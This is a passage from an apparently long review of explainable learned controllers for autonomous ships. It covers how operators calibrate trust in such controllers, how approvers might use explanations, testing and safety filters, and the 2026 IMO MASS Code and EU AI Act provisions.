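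Of these, explanations bear most directly on the need for user-friendly systems and training. They could also help with human control and manual override, because an officer has to know when to take over, and with behaviour in difficult conditions. One respondent did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres unless it took the bad-weather route. An explanation could show why the ship had chosen another route, but the respondent would presumably still prefer it to take the bad-weather route.

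Two more topics, the reliability of automation and its controlled introduction, require testing, and explanations might help expose faults during those tests. Explanations can do little to address five others: who will do the maintenance and evacuate passengers, how the ship will cope with emergencies such as a total loss of power, whether it has backup systems, whether enough crew remain, and whether people stay on board.

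Aalberg was surprised that many seafarers worried most about losing their skills and becoming too dependent on the technology. Some of Jirak and colleagues' respondents had the same fear about junior officers, who might stop judging traffic for themselves. Explanations could teach those officers something, but an assistant that always supplies both the answer and the reason could also leave them with less practice.

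### When the system is wrong

The main objection to explanations for operators is that they can overload people who are already busy, or persuade them to follow a system that is making a mistake. Jirak and colleagues reply that designers should aim for calibrated trust, where operators rely on a system when it is reliable and override it when it is not. This is the right aim, but testing whether explanations achieve it requires measuring at least how often operators accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

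An invented example shows why one measurement is not enough. A system gives advice 100 times and is wrong ten times. Without explanations, an officer accepts 80 of the 90 correct recommendations and rejects six of the ten wrong ones, making 86 good decisions. With explanations, the officer accepts 88 of the correct recommendations but rejects only three of the wrong ones. The number of good decisions rises to 91, but the officer follows seven bad recommendations instead of four. If following any bad recommendation could end in a collision, the explanations have made the ship less safe.

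Experiments have produced mixed results on this point. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe studies in which more information led people to accept more correct proposals and reject more incorrect ones. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, note that transparency can also bias people towards agreeing. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, cite other experiments in which people became no better at rejecting wrong advice, and sometimes became worse.

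Gegoff and colleagues tested whether the recommendation itself was part of the problem. They had 142 students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The students saw no extra information, a moderate amount or a large amount about how the system had assessed the vehicles, and this information was sometimes wrong. For half of the missions they also received a recommendation. Extra information led to faster decisions, higher trust and lower perceived workload, but it made decisions significantly more accurate only when a recommendation came with it. Yet with recommendations the students were worse at telling whether the information was accurate, which an operator needs to be able to do when the system fails.

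Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested an aid that recommended turning left or right in a simplified ship simulator. In the first experiment, 72 psychology students faced 32 situations that required a turn, and the aid gave the wrong direction in four. The researchers explained beforehand which factors the aid considered. The students followed its advice more often than participants in an earlier study, and steered more safely. But the researchers had also changed the aid to account for the collision regulations, so the improvement may have come partly from advice that was easier to accept. In the second experiment, half of the participants also saw how confident the aid was in each recommendation, which brought no benefit.

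Participants' stated trust was only weakly related to whether they followed the advice. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which people who trusted automation more were not reliably more likely to depend on it. The user tests that Gjærum and colleagues propose would therefore need to record interventions and errors, because asking operators about trust would not show whether they would take over in time.

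Giving operators a reason for an aid's choice may not improve their performance much. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and Smith asked participants to find a ship behaving in a hostile way, using an aid that highlighted the most likely one. Half of them also read why the aid had chosen that ship, but the explanation had little effect on any aspect of their performance.

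### Choosing the moment

Because explanations take time to read and are often unnecessary, Jose and colleagues suggest providing them on request. This would reduce the load on operators in simple encounters, but an operator who has wrongly come to trust the controller has no reason to ask, because they don't suspect a problem.

Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares propose an alternative in their *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies of autonomous ships. Their system would estimate the operator's mental state in real time and adjust what it explains and when, to prevent overload and speed up takeovers. It would need a reliable way to measure that state, and a wrong estimate could hide an explanation when the operator needed it.

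Their review also finds that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Operators most need to understand the controller at these times, but they also have the least time to read an explanation, and the navigators in van de Merwe and colleagues' experiment were slower when the screen showed the system's reasoning. Operators may gain more from learning the controller's limits before the voyage, as the drivers who coped better with a failing car had done, and from a display that warns them early when the ship is approaching those limits.

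## Explanations as evidence for those who approve ships

Before an operator watches a learned controller work, someone has to decide whether the ship may sail with it. Explanation methods can be slow at this stage, but the people deciding did not build the controller and need evidence they can check themselves.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, writes international rules, but individual ships are approved by the flag state, the country that registers them. Flag states often leave the technical checks to classification societies, which publish technical standards and inspect ships against them. In *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025) explain that the builder of an unconventional ship has to demonstrate that it is at least as safe as a conventional one. The researchers,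 who work for the classification society DNV, point out that this principle is hard to apply because nobody has a good measure of how safely human navigators perform.

### One sentence on assurance and the paper behind it

Lekkas's papers contain little about approval. Gjærum and colleagues propose linear model trees as part of a "digital assurance framework", but do not describe the framework or what it would have to demonstrate. None of their later displays is for an approving body.

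Explanation was also not prominent in the assurance research at Lekkas's centre, AutoShip, which has a separate work package for safety and assurance. In *Safety and Assurance of Autonomous Ships*, Lundteigen and Utne (2022) listed what industry and researchers lacked. The list included ways to turn regulations into technical requirements and to account for software faults in risk assessments, but not ways to explain networks.

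Gjærum and colleagues concede that attributions are not a full explanation, but call them a potentially important part of technical assurance. Their source for this is *Trustworthy versus Explainable AI in Autonomous Vessels*, by Jon Arne Glomsrud and three co-authors, in the *Proceedings of the International Seminar on Safety and Security of Autonomous Vessels* (2020). Glomsrud's team distinguishes four audiences for explanations: developers, the people who assure a system, its end users, and outsiders. They hold that explanations can and must count as evidence of trustworthiness.

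The claim that explanations can serve as evidence for those who approve ships is much easier to defend than the claim that they must be provided. Glomsrud also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Vasanthan and colleagues, which bases trust mainly on testing and accepts that independent testers may treat a navigation system as a black box, judging only its behaviour.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because several explanation methods don't require access to a network's internals. An approver could fit a linear model tree to recorded states and commands, or search for counterfactuals by feeding invented states to the controller. Producing explanations independently would also protect the approver from a builder who submits only favorable ones.

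### What an explanation can add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method is common in aerospace. Molloy (2025), in *The transformation of maritime operations*, considers it promising for autonomous ships because newer maritime standards set goals and leave builders to show how they have met them. He reports that unfamiliarity with such standards has delayed approval even for trials.

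A safety case for the docking ship might claim that the controller berths as safely as a crew would in one harbour, in light wind and with no other traffic. It would have to support this with three further claims: that collisions are rare enough in those conditions, that the ship can detect when the conditions no longer hold, and that something else will stop the ship if the controller fails.

Explanations mainly help an approver judge whether good test results will carry over to situations outside the tests. Suppose the network has learned to slow the ship according to its distance from the berth, and its distance from the nearest obstacle has almost no effect. This works in the training harbour because the two distances shrink together, but the same network might hit a barge moored in front of the berth. An approver who saw an attribution that gave obstacles almost no weight would have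 reason to add a barge to the simulation and see what happened.

An attribution that gave obstacles plenty of weight would be less informative, because the ship might still hit the barge. The attribution could misdescribe the network, or the network could respond to the barge in the wrong way. Explanations are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in a safety case than for completing one.

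They also do not supply a failure rate. If a controller fails with probability p in each docking, and the dockings are independent, the chance of n faultless dockings in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p dockings without a failure. For a rate of one in 10,000, that means about 30,000 dockings, or 41 years for a ship that docks twice a day. Gjærum and colleagues evaluated their first tree on 1,000 simulated runs. Even with no failures, that many runs would only support a claim of fewer than three failures per 1,000.

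### Approving a network without explaining it

Simulation can provide that many runs. Vasanthan and colleagues describe a framework in which one program generates scenarios, the navigation system runs through them in simulation, and another program scores the results. A search then directs the next scenarios towards situations that went badly. Human testers set up the process, spot-check cases and investigate odd results. They look first for failures that would probably occur within months of operation, then for rarer ones, until the remaining risk is acceptable.

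Scoring is difficult because the collision regulations contain phrases such as "ample time" and "good seamanship" that are hard to turn into numbers. A simulator can also model the ship or the sea inaccurately. The new international code for autonomous ships, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), allows simulated tests but not as a replacement for full-scale ones.

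This testing doesn't require an explanation of the network. Vasanthan and colleagues expect testers to learn a system's logic and limits by working closely with it, but testers can gain that understanding by watching how it behaves. Explanations might still help them work out whether two simulated collisions had the same cause.

Formal verification aims at more than a large sample. It uses mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property in every situation that a model covers. Here a transparent controller has a real advantage. Each leaf of a linear model tree covers a range of values for every input, from l_f to u_f, so the largest command that its formula can produce is

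c + Σ_f max(w_f l_f, w_f u_f)

where c is the formula's constant and w_f is the coefficient of input f. A program could do this sum for each of the 681 leaves in the first docking tree and prove, for example, that the bow thruster never exceeds a certain force when an obstacle is within ten metres. Rørvik's network is much harder to check, because its 800 hidden units can divide the same states into far too many pieces to examine one by one.

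But the proof would apply only to the tree, so it would guarantee nothing about the ship while the network steers, however closely the tree imitates the network. A limit on one command also does not prove that a whole docking is safe, which would require a model of how the ship moves. The advantage is therefore a reason to use a transparent controller, but it adds little to the case for explaining an opaque one.

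The remaining route is a separate safety layer, like the predictive filter in the AutoShip research by Vaaler, Husa and colleagues. A typical filter takes the network's proposed command u_net and chooses the command u that minimises

‖u − u_net‖

among those from which its model predicts a safe path. If the proposal is safe, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that restores safety.

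An approver can assess such a filter without knowing why the network proposed a given command. But someone must understand the filter, including its model of the ship and its definition of a safe path, so the filter has to be transparent instead of the network. The protection also depends on how independent the filter and the network are. If they share a laser scanner that misses a barge, the filter will pass a dangerous command as safe.

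### Restricting the network and calling for help

In *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (2022), Murray, Rødseth and colleagues at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, propose combining several of these safeguards with explanations. They hold that nobody can guarantee a learned model's performance in every situation. They would therefore let it act only within an operational envelope, a defined set of conditions that the automation can handle, and have it call a human operator when the risk or its own uncertainty becomes too high. Approval would then depend less on accuracy in all situations than on whether the system detects its limits in time.

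Monte Carlo dropout is one way to estimate uncertainty. A program runs the network several times on the same input, each time leaving out a random selection of its weights. If the outputs are close together, the input is probably similar to the training data. If they are widely spread, the network may not have had enough relevant training data. Murray and colleagues treat this as separate from explanation.

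They also give a good example of what explanations could contribute. A network that recognises ships in camera images can produce a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced its answer. The map could show that the network identified a ship mainly from the background, in which case it may be correct in every test and wrong in another harbour. A test score alone would not reveal this problem. They warn, however, that explanations may make things worse for operators who cannot understand them.

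The proposal depends heavily on the uncertainty estimate, which can be wrong. If a network gives closely grouped answers that are all wrong, nobody receives a warning. Murray and colleagues therefore call for extensive testing of whether models can identify their limits and hand over safely. SINTEF's later article *Autonomous ships are on the horizon* calls for first making AI systems aware of their uncertainty and then finding out why they make their choices, with thorough testing in both cases. Handover also needs an operator who is ready to take control.

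Linear model trees might serve as another kind of warning. The first docking tree differed most from the network in runs where the network failed, so Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a large difference could alert a supervisor. They did not measure how many failures this would catch or how often it would give a false alarm, and those two numbers would be more useful to an approver than the attributions.

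SINTEF's proposal includes a role for explanations, but it does not fully support Lekkas's use of deep learning. Murray and colleagues think AI is best suited to detecting and classifying objects, which are well-defined tasks. Choosing how to manoeuvre around other ships is harder because it depends on what the people aboard them will do. Murray and colleagues also consider it unrealistic to certify a system that continues to learn at sea, because the ship would gradually come to differ from the one an authority approved. Rørvik's network avoids that problem as long as nobody retrains it.

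### What the rules require in late 2026

No binding international rule yet requires explanations from a ship's controller. IMO adopted the MASS Code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary code for cargo ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), work on a mandatory version will follow in 2028, with adoption expected by July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

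Under the Code, the flag state or an organisation that it recognises issues a safety certificate after reviewing the design, the risk assessment and the test results. Several provisions bear on learned controllers:

| Subject | Provision | Does it require an explanation of the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Mainly independent safeguards, in proportion to the risk | No |
| Operating conditions | Defined limits, and systems that can detect whether they are within them | No, if the limits are measurable, such as wind speed |
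| Records | Data for reconstructing operations and automated decisions, kept for at least 30 days | No |
| Human oversight | Crew and remote operators who can interpret outputs, verify decisions "as appropriate" and intervene | Not expressly, but explanations may help |
| Software | Transparency and explainability "for all decision-making processes" | Open to interpretation |

The provision on records could make some explanations unnecessary during a voyage. If the log contains every state the network received and investigators have a copy of the network, they can compute attributions and counterfactuals after an accident, when they have time to study them.

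The software provision comes closest to what Lekkas and his co-authors want. Its wording could cover every decision a network makes. But the Code describes the purpose as an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, supported by auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A builder could argue that good records of the training, the reward function and the tests are enough. The documents the Code lists for approval include a risk assessment, a verification plan and test reports, but no explanations of individual decisions.

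The Code is more naturally read as calling for understandable decision-making than for a separate explanation of each of the roughly 750 actions in a docking. A strict flag state could still use the same provision to reject Rørvik's network, because the Code calls for software that is transparent as well as explainable and defines neither term. In Gjærum and colleagues' sense of transparency, running a tree beside the network makes the network itself no more transparent. IMO also sets no standard for how accurate an explanation must be, so a misleading one might satisfy the wording.

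The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets more detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee and stop them. Neither article requires an explanation of each output. The articles also do not apply directly to marine equipment, which the Act places among products with their own safety legislation, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for that equipment. The dates on which the two articles take effect for other high-risk systems therefore do not determine when a ship's controller must comply.

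Classification societies have mostly based their guidelines for autonomous ships on IMO's general procedure for approving alternative designs. In 2022, Murray and colleagues found that these guidelines did not cover AI in detail, and that DNV's separate framework for data-driven models lacked a link to ship approval. In DNV slides from November 2025, Hafver presents the assurance of AI-enabled systems as an explicit argument made up of claims, evidence and assumptions. Different companies can each assure their own part, with "assurance contracts" to keep the parts consistent. An explanation of a network would fit into such an argument as evidence for a particular claim, such as that the controller responds to obstacles and not just to the berth. The approver would then need evidence that the explanation is accurate.
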